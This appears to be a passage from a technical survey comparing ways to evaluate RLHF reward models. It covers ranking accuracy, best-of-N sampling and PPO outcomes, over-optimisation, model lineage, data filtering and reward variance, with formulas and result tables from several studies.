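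Adding a KL penalty of 0.05 to PPO raised the Spearman correlation to 0.67 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank to 0.40, so accuracy was better at ordering the whole group of reward models but worse at identifying the best one. Without the penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 in this comparison but 0.61 in the main experiment, which used the same reward models. Wen and colleagues don't explain the difference. If it comes from rerunning PPO, the 0.61 figure is rather unstable.

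Random label errors are also only one of the ways reward models can differ. Published reward models differ in their base models and data, and their mistakes may follow patterns that a policy can exploit. Wen and colleagues ran two further best-of-N experiments, one with reward models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on the same data and one with reward models trained on different amounts of data. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well in the second experiment, possibly because its reward models had very similar accuracies. They also used various public reward models to select the best of 32 responses, then had GPT-4o grade the selections. Higher accuracy again went with higher grades, but reward models with similar accuracy led to noticeably different grades.

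### Which comparisons to include

A developer might build a test set from the policy's own responses, since the reward model will have to score those during training. Wen and colleagues found that replacing the original RewardBench responses with ones from the policy's starting model raised the Spearman correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. With responses from an unrelated model, Vicuna-7B, the correlation was 0.53 for PPO and 0.70 for best-of-N.

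The quality of the responses in the test set mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues sampled many responses to each prompt, sorted them by ground truth reward, and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it was most predictive when the test set paired a response near the top with one from the middle. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so late in training the reward model mostly has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. A test set full of obviously bad responses barely measures that ability.

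How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the prompts. For best-of-N on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics comparisons had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. A developer who cares about one subject should therefore test on that subject, at least for best-of-N. With PPO, accuracy on mathematics comparisons was instead the worst predictor of results on mathematics, with a correlation of 0.15. PPO updates one set of weights using all the prompts, so a reward model's errors on chat or safety prompts can also affect how the policy answers mathematics problems.

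Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning had little effect on the correlation between accuracy and best-of-N results. For PPO, the Spearman correlation kept falling as the share of rewritten prompts grew. Public benchmarks rarely contain the prompts a developer will train on, so their accuracy figures may predict PPO results less well than this experiment suggests.

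Another option is to collect more responses to each prompt. Five responses form ten pairs instead of one, and the reward model has to order all of them. Across many samples of responses, this raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These improvements are small, since the standard deviation between samples of single pairs was 0.04 to 0.05. Replacing accuracy with a rank correlation over the five responses added another 0.01 to 0.02.

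A measure of calibration was a far worse predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. Calibration is how closely the gap between two scores matches the probability that the higher-scoring response is better. A reward model's score gaps can all be too large without changing which response scores higher, so poor calibration doesn't necessarily lead to poor choices.

When the total number of responses was fixed, using more responses per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. To account for labelling effort, Wen and colleagues also simulated labellers who sort the responses through noisy pairwise judgments. When the number of judgments was fixed instead, more responses per prompt helped only a little for best-of-N and made no clear difference for PPO.

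### Why equal accuracy can hide different over-optimisation

A simple model shows when accuracy should be enough. Suppose the reward model's score is $r=r_G+z$, where the ground truth reward $r_G$ and the noise $z$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$. A response with a very high score is then probably good, but its noise is probably high too, so its true quality is on average less exceptional than its score. Wen and colleagues call this the regressional Goodhart effect, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

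With both averages set to zero, the share of a policy's proxy reward that is real is

$$d=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

More noise lowers both $d$ and accuracy. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation between the two numerically, but it also has a simple exact form:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14…, not a policy. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to $d=0.5$, so a policy with an average proxy reward of 4 would have an average ground truth reward of 2. At 60% accuracy only about a tenth of the proxy reward is real, and at 90% accuracy about nine-tenths is.

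Under these assumptions, two reward models with the same accuracy lose the same share of their proxy reward, and further optimisation never makes the policy worse. Neither result held for real reward models. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model trained with no swapped labels as the ground truth, best-of-N selection caused almost no decline in ground truth reward, however many responses it chose from. When they used one trained with 15% of its labels swapped, ground truth reward eventually fell for nearly every candidate reward model. Some candidates in the first group had similar accuracy to candidates in the second.

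The noise model fails when a reward model's errors are concentrated on particular responses. Suppose a prompt has ten possible responses, which form 45 pairs. Reward model A swaps the best response with the second best, the third with the fourth, and so on. Reward model B puts the sixth-best response at the top and orders the other nine correctly. Each gets five pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 89%. A policy that learns to produce the highest-scoring response will produce the second-best response if trained on A and the sixth-best if trained on B.

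Accuracy is an average over the pairs in the test set, whereas optimisation selects for the responses with the highest scores. If B's overrated response is rare, a test set may not include it, and B will look better than A.

### A test against human votes

In the experiments with swapped labels, a reward model stood in for human judgment. Frick and colleagues instead compared accuracy with real votes, using the nine reward models and the Chatbot Arena test described earlier. The main part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 chat models, each pair with a vote by a Chatbot Arena user. Another part has 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each prompt.

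To train the policies, Frick and colleagues sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all 16, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response in a DPO training pair. They took the rejected response from a randomly chosen rank in that reward model's ordering, using the same ranks for every reward model.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes, excluding ties, and its policy's Arena score, which comes from users' votes on the trained policies. The middle column gives a coarser measure, the Spearman correlation between how each reward model's preferences rank the 20 chat models and how human votes rank them.

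| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Agreement on the ranking of chat models | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 1173 |
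| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 0.86 | 1172 |

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the Arena scores. The correlation is about 0.71 using the accuracies in the table, which cover all prompts, and 0.79 using accuracy on coding prompts alone. The most accurate reward model also trained the best policy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have had zero selection regret.

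Agreement on the ranking of chat models was almost unrelated to the Arena scores. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chat models best but had the lowest accuracy, and the policy trained with it scored slightly below the starting model. Ranking whole models averages over thousands of answers, so many individual mistakes cancel out. In training, the reward model chooses between individual responses from a single model, and every mistake can enter the data.

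Human votes have their own bias, towards longer answers. A baseline that favoured the longer answer had an accuracy of 59.8%, higher than three of the nine reward models. One of those three, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, was used to train the fourth-best policy. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, the baseline's accuracy was 6%. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the scores' correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy on checkable answers didn't change.

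Frick and colleagues also compared ways of combining results from six categories of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and instruction following. They put the categories on a common scale and found that nearly every measure predicted Arena scores better when they gave more weight to a reward model's weakest categories. For accuracy, the correlation with Arena scores peaked at 0.80. Under this weighting, a reward model with accuracies of 61%, 60% and 60% ranks above one with 66%, 65% and 55%, despite its lower average. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any category.

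The original RewardBench did much worse, and its scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues had chosen popular, recent reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the result concerns differences among high scorers. RewardBench might still separate good reward models from poor ones, but a developer who picked the top scorer from this group would have done badly.

### How much nine reward models can show

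A correlation from nine reward models is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation $c$ into a number $z$ with an approximately normal distribution:

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+c}{1-c}=\frac12\ln\frac{1.77}{0.23}=1.02$$

The standard error of $z$ is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is $1/\sqrt6=0.41$ for nine reward models. The 95% interval for $z$ is therefore $1.02\pm1.96\times0.41$, or 0.22 to 1.82. Converting the ends back into correlations gives an interval of about 0.22 to 0.95, so accuracy could be anything from a weak predictor to an almost perfect one. With 30 reward models and the same correlation, the interval would be 0.57 to 0.88.

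Even this interval is probably optimistic. The Fisher transformation assumes a random sample of reward models, and Frick and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category on the same nine models, so a combination could more easily reach a high correlation by luck. The improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 for weak categories is tiny compared with the interval's width. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which come from the same family. Without them, the correlation between accuracy over all prompts and Arena score falls from 0.71 to about 0.28.

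Using DPO limits the conclusion further. DPO works offline, so training couldn't steer the policy towards responses that exploit a reward model's flaws, as PPO or GRPO can. Choosing the best of 16 responses as a training example is closer to best-of-N than to RL, and in Wen and colleagues' experiments accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than it predicted PPO results. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that online algorithms may be more prone to over-optimisation and may need different qualities in a reward model.

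### Newer tests with online training

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a clear case where accuracy did not predict the results of online training. They used generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE's human preference data. The researchers then used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. Proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on independent benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

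Across all the reward models Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy had a Pearson correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average benchmark score, depending on the test set. Much of this weakness probably comes from RRM-32B. Among the six other reward models whose policy scores they list, the correlations are about 0.81 for HelpSteer3, 0.66 for RewardBench 2 and 0.65 for PPE. Accuracy therefore predicted policy scores fairly well for most of the reward models but very poorly for RRM-32B. Such an exception matters more than a good average to a developer who can do only one RL run.

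Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasons the reward models gave, using Gemini 3 Pro to compare them with a reference explanation. A reward model can prefer the right answer for the wrong reason, for example because it uses bullet points, when it is actually better because it is more empathetic. A policy trained with that reward model could learn to add bullet points without becoming more empathetic. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with the wrong reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

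They therefore proposed counting only the comparisons in which both the choice and the reasons are right. This stricter score had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' results. On HelpSteer3, its correlation across the six reward models other than RRM-32B is about 0.90, compared with 0.81 for plain accuracy. The evidence is promising but thin, since Lai and colleagues had trained two of the six specifically to give the right reasons. The method also can't evaluate an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number.

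Other teams have seen similar mismatches. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that, in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter policy, RewardBench scores matched reward model quality overall, but a higher score didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Resistance to reward hacking mattered more than the score. The smallest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, tended to make the policy's answers longer, while the 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. Raychev and colleagues found that even among checkpoints of a single judge, the most accurate may not be the best to train against.

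### Choosing training data across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring responses from a large collection. Accuracy can be misleading here for a different reason: it only compares responses to the same prompt. If a reward model adds a constant $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$,

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$$

then every comparison within that prompt comes out the same, but the prompt's responses all move up or down relative to those for other prompts.

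Suppose people rate two responses to one prompt 4 and 3, and two responses to another prompt 2 and 1. Reward model A gives the four responses scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Reward model B gives them 1, 0, 3 and 2. Both models have perfect accuracy within each prompt. If a developer keeps the two highest-scoring of the four responses, their average human rating is 3.5 using A and 1.5 using B.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured this effect with trained reward models. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on HelpSteer prompts that each had four human-rated responses. One version learned to match both the differences between responses and the average rating for each prompt, while another learned only the differences. They then used each version to keep the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts.

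| Model size | Training target | Accuracy within prompts | Average rating of the selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Differences and prompt averages | 73.4% | 0.095 points higher |
| 0.6 billion | Differences only | 74.2% | – |
| 1.7 billion | Differences and prompt averages | 75.3% | 0.118 points higher |
| 1.7 billion | Differences only | 76.1% | – |

At both sizes, the more accurate version selected worse data. The differences were small on HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, but they had the same sign with all five random seeds.

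Another experiment changed the scores of six public reward models without retraining them. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated separate reference responses and subtracted the average score of these responses from each candidate's score. Accuracy did not change, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original scores had selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection, so the largest fall removed most of the benefit of filtering.

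The problem matters less for the RL step. RLOO and GRPO compare each response with others to the same prompt, so a constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels out. It matters when a developer uses the same reward model to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning or to filter preference data before training. It is unclear whether the better selections also produce better policies. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train one policy on data selected by the original scores and another on data selected by the adjusted scores, and found no difference between the two policies. Both won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from, so the training may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

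## Best-of-N sampling as a substitute for RL

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and selects the one the reward model scores highest. This directly tests the quality of the reward model's top choices, which ranking accuracy doesn't show. It doesn't require training a policy, so it suits large groups of candidates. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling and 17 with PPO.

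### How the test works

A comparison of several reward models has four steps:

1. Sample N responses to each test prompt from the starting policy.
2. Grade every response against the ground truth, using a program, a judge or a gold reward model.
3. Have each candidate reward model score all the responses, and record its top choice for each prompt.
4. Average the grades of each candidate's top choices, and rank the candidates by this average.

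The developer generates and grades the responses only once, however many reward models are being compared. With 1,000 prompts and N = 16, there are 16,000 responses, and each extra reward model adds only 16,000 scores to compute. The developer can't reuse responses this way with RL, because each reward model produces a different policy with its own responses. Using the same responses also makes the comparison less noisy, since an unusually good batch helps every reward model.

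The same responses can show how quality changes with N. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes an estimator that considers every possible subset of N responses at once. Suppose there are $M$ responses to a prompt, sorted from the lowest reward model score to the highest. The response in position $i$ is the top choice of a subset if the other $N-1$ members all rank below it, so the estimated quality of best-of-N is

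$$\hat Q(N)=\sum_{i=N}^{M}\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\;r_G\big(y_{(i)}\big)$$

where $r_G(y_{(i)})$ is the ground truth reward of the response in position $i$. If four responses have ground truth rewards of 2, 5, 8 and 6 in that order, the estimates for N = 1 to 4 are 5.25, 6.5, 6.5 and 6. Quality first rises because the reward model avoids the worst responses. It then falls because the reward model more often gets to pick its favourite, which isn't the best one. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the curve rose quickly, flattened and could eventually fall. Two candidates' curves can cross, so a ranking at a single N may not hold at another.

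Many researchers use best-of-16 sampling and treat the result as a reward model's downstream performance. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, for example, checks its benchmark this way.

The test works only if the responses vary in quality, because when all 16 responses to a prompt are correct, every reward model gets the same result. Malik and colleagues tried several strong chat models as the source of responses, but too many of the answers were correct, so they used a weaker model, the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B. A developer with a strong policy would need harder prompts instead.

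### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Picking the best of N responses has the same effect as sampling once from a new policy, and a short calculation gives that policy's KL divergence from the starting one. Let $u$ be the probability that a fresh response to the prompt scores no higher than a given response. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N to fall below some level $t$, all N samples must, which has probability $t^N$. The density of $u$ is therefore $Nu^{N-1}$, and the KL divergence is

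$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The table also gives the win rate, the probability that the best-of-N response scores higher than a single fresh sample. It is $N/(N+1)$, since the highest of $N+1$ samples is equally likely to be any of them.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate by the reward model's own scores |
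|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 32 | 2.5 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | over 99.99% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The win-rate formula is also an upper bound. If a policy has just two equally likely answers, the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples, which is true for most long answers but not for a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

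There is a theoretical case for using best-of-N in place of RL. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes that best-of-N and RL with a KL penalty both reweight the starting policy's distribution. The ideal result of RL with penalty $\beta$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In examples worked out by Beirami and colleagues, best-of-N came close to the highest win rate any policy can reach at the same KL divergence.

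But RL's weighting of responses depends on the size of their scores, whereas best-of-N's depends only on their order. Suppose a policy gives three responses with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Reward model A scores them 0, 1 and 2, and reward model B scores them 0, 1 and 10. Best-of-16 picks the third response 81% of the time with either model. With $\beta=1$, the ideal RL policy produces it 28% of the time with A and 99.9% of the time with B. This difference doesn't show up in best-of-N, but it makes B the better reward model for RL if the third response really is the best, and the more harmful one if both models overrate it.

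### Responses that best-of-N doesn't reach

Best-of-N picks from N samples of the starting policy, so it can make a response at most N times as likely. If the policy writes a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, that kind appears among 16 samples about 0.16% of the time. Badly overrating it would therefore barely lower a reward model's score in a best-of-16 test. RL has no such limit because each update builds on the last, so a rare kind of answer can become common enough to be sampled often and reinforced further.

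In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically train a policy by RL to a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting policy before true quality began to fall. At that divergence, a typical response from the trained policy is roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely as it was under the starting policy. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

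The gap between 1.8 and 10 nats probably overstates the difference. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the results looked much more similar, although RL eventually reached a higher peak in ground truth reward. KL divergence also varies between RL runs. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which used checkable rewards, a weaker KL penalty let the policy move further, usually with lower average scores. Starting from a less trained model also led to a larger KL divergence for the same reward.

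A small experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows why it matters how far the policy moves during training. The policy picked points on a plane, and the reward model was a tiny neural network trained on points from the starting policy. The reward model ranked those points accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and true reward rose and then declined. A best-of-N test on the starting policy would have measured this reward model only where it was accurate.

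Studies disagree about how often RL on checkable tasks goes beyond what the starting policy could reach. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. RL made correct answers more reliable, but rarely added to the problems a model could solve within eight attempts. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger effect for models that draw pictures by writing code. It estimates that an early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples to match later ones, though this estimate extrapolates fitted lines far beyond the data. Both studies looked only at good answers that RL might discover. A developer comparing learned reward models also has to worry about bad answers that a reward model overrates.

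### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues provide the largest direct comparison of best-of-N sampling and RL. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, chosen to avoid overlap with the tests used to grade policies. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

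For the best-of-16 test, each of the 113 reward models chose among Tulu 3's responses to seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average benchmark results. The factual accuracy section was the best single predictor, and the mathematics section predicted mathematics and coding results especially well. The reward models ranged from very poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

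The PPO runs started from the same Tulu 3 model, which averaged 54.1 on the nine benchmarks used to grade the policies. The table groups the 17 reward models by how they relate to that model.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, matching prompts, labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
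| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained against them with PPO scored within 1.2 points of each other. Above a modest level of quality, a better benchmark score made no visible difference to PPO. Their best-of-16 scores span almost six points, but the order of those scores had a Spearman correlation of 0 with the PPO order. The one with the lowest best-of-16 score produced the fourth-best policy. The PPO differences are small enough to be mostly noise, so there may have been no real order to predict.

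### Lineage and prompts

The three reward models in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. They had the highest scores on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, but the policies trained with them barely improved on the starting policy. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and got the same result. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training.

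The reward model that ranked first on best-of-16 produced a policy averaging 54.5, while the best policy averaged 60.7, so the selection regret is $100(60.7-54.5)/(60.7-54.1)$, or 94%. Picking one of the 17 reward models at random would have given an average regret of 54%. The top reward model on best-of-16 also ranked first on RewardBench 2, and Malik and colleagues found that other accuracy benchmarks also predicted best-of-N performance well and PPO performance poorly.

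The experiments don't establish why lineage matters so much, but they suggest some possible causes. Reward models slightly favoured text from their own base model's family. This bias has little effect in best-of-N when a single policy writes all the responses, but in RL the policy can drift towards the favoured style. PPO's value model is another possible cause, since a copy of a reward model from another lineage may be worse at predicting the policy's rewards. If so, the effect should be weaker with RLOO or GRPO, which have no value model. The tests also used the reward model on different prompts. In best-of-16 it chose among answers to the benchmark questions themselves, while PPO trained the policy on other prompts and the policy had to apply what it learned to the benchmark.

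Performance fell less when the reward model and PPO used different training prompts. Two reward models built on Tulu 3 were trained only on Skywork's preference data, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. Their policies scored one to four points below those in the first row. Best-of-16 results partly predicted this, because both reward models did worse than eight of the nine in the first row, although their RewardBench 2 scores were high.

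Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model with the method and data of a high-scoring one, instead of downloading its checkpoint. They recommend starting from the developer's own policy lineage and including prompts like those planned for RL. Three of their reward models, all trained for one pass over the combined Skywork and Tulu data with the same learning rate, show the benefit of matching the lineage. The two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 71.9 and 72.9 on RewardBench 2, and the policies trained with them averaged 55.8 and 54.5. The one built on Tulu 3 scored only 67.9, but its policy averaged 60.4.

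A policy can still improve when its reward model comes from a different lineage. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with several public reward models, including ones from the InternLM and Skywork series. All of them raised its scores slightly on two chat benchmarks. The study doesn't isolate the effect of lineage, so the gains might have been larger with a matching reward model.

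### Six reward models for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* used both tests on a different kind of task, answering questions to suit a particular user. For each of 2,830 questions, it pairs a response that meets the user's stated criteria with one that is good in general but ignores them. The paper used six reward models to select the best of 16 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and then to train that model by PPO without a KL penalty. A larger Qwen model graded the results against each user's criteria. Before PPO, the 0.5B model's average score was 0.136.

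| Reward model | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The two orders differ only in the fourth and fifth places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94. A random order of six would agree this closely less than 1% of the time. Best-of-16 ranked the best reward model first, so its selection regret was zero.

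Best-of-16 ranked the reward models well, but it predicted the size and direction of the changes from PPO less well and didn't show which reward models were unsafe to train against. All six improved on the starting policy in best-of-16, but two made it worse in PPO. The policy trained with Skywork-V2-8B averaged slightly above the starting policy only because a large improvement on lifestyle questions outweighed collapses on the other two subjects.

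The benchmark's accuracy scores were much weaker predictors. Their Spearman correlation was 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, and a random ordering of six models would reach at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Most of the disagreement comes from InternLM2-1.8B, which had the lowest accuracy but the second-best result in both best-of-16 and PPO. The researchers describe the rankings as statistically robust, but their confidence intervals cover only the accuracy scores, not the variation between PPO runs.

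### When best-of-N and RL agree

Best-of-N is most useful for finding reward models that are clearly bad. Among the 12 reward models in Malik and colleagues' study with the same lineage and matching prompts, the best-of-N ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with the PPO ranking. The correlation was 0 among nine of them, so the agreement came from the other three, which had reversed labels. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than it predicted PPO results, which also suggests that the two methods depend on somewhat different qualities in a reward model.

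Comparing only reward models of the same lineage seems sensible but may not be enough. *Personalized RewardBench* found close agreement between best-of-N sampling and RL, but none of its six reward models came from the policy's family, so lineage gave none of them an obvious advantage. In Malik and colleagues' study, best-of-16 and PPO ranked the three Llama-based reward models in exactly opposite orders. With only three models, this would happen by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence either way.

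Best-of-N results should agree better with RL results when a strong KL penalty or a short run keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model then scores responses similar to those in the best-of-N test. No study here varied the length of RL to check this.

A developer should therefore check lineage and training prompts before running best-of-N. In Malik and colleagues' study, removing the five mismatched reward models would have changed best-of-16's top choice to one whose policy averaged 60.4, cutting selection regret from 94% to about 5%. Picking at random from the remaining 12 would have given an average regret of about 50%, mostly because three of them were trained on reversed labels. Without those three, the average would have been only about 10%, so best-of-N would have improved little on a random pick.

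## Measures that depend on the policy being trained

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that orders every response correctly always gives the best possible best-of-N result, because best-of-N sampling uses only the order of scores. They also prove that the same reward model can be a poor choice for RL. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a policy is likely to write, the policy learns slowly, even when the reward model ranks those responses correctly.

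### Reward variance

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over a policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on prompt $x$. The second form is half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term for a reward model's uncertainty about a single response, which reflects disagreement among labellers.

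Reward variance takes little compute to measure and needs no labels. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses from the starting policy to each of 500 prompts, scored all 5,000 with each reward model, and averaged the variance over the prompts. A developer can generate the responses once and reuse them for every candidate reward model.

Multiplying a reward model's scores by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, so reward models need a common scale before their variances can be compared. Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 responses. This makes the total variance 1, so the average variance within prompts is the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences in average score between prompts, which can't be used to train a policy to prefer one response to a prompt over another. For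 ArmoRM, which served as the ground truth, the share within prompts was only 0.256.

### Why low variance slows training

The effect is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which stores a separate logit $\theta_y$ for every possible response. The gradient of the average reward with respect to that logit is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]=\pi(y\mid x)\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

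Squaring these terms and adding them up gives the squared length of the gradient. Since no probability exceeds 1,

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)^2\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\;\le\;\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2=\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$$

The gradient's norm is therefore at most the standard deviation of the rewards. When the reward variance is low, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy, so each update changes the policy very little.

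A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective also shrink with the variance. Their theorem covers language models that generate text token by token, with rewards between −1 and 1. Without a KL penalty, the time $t_\gamma$ needed to raise the average reward by $\gamma$ satisfies

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{1-e^{-\gamma/9}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

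where $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens and $J$ limits how strongly the network's logits respond to changes in its weights. The bound applies to ground truth reward as well as proxy reward. If the variance is 10,000 times lower, the minimum time is $10{,}000^{1/3}\approx21.5$ times longer. For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues prove a steeper bound, with a power of −1/2, which makes it 100 times longer.

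The theorem can't forecast the number of training steps. With responses of up to 512 tokens, $8L^2$ is about two million, so the guaranteed minimum is tiny. Because it is only a minimum, high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The proof also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples.

### Why rescaling doesn't solve the problem

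Multiplying all the scores by a large number would raise their variance, but it would also amplify the noise in the gradient estimates. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results.

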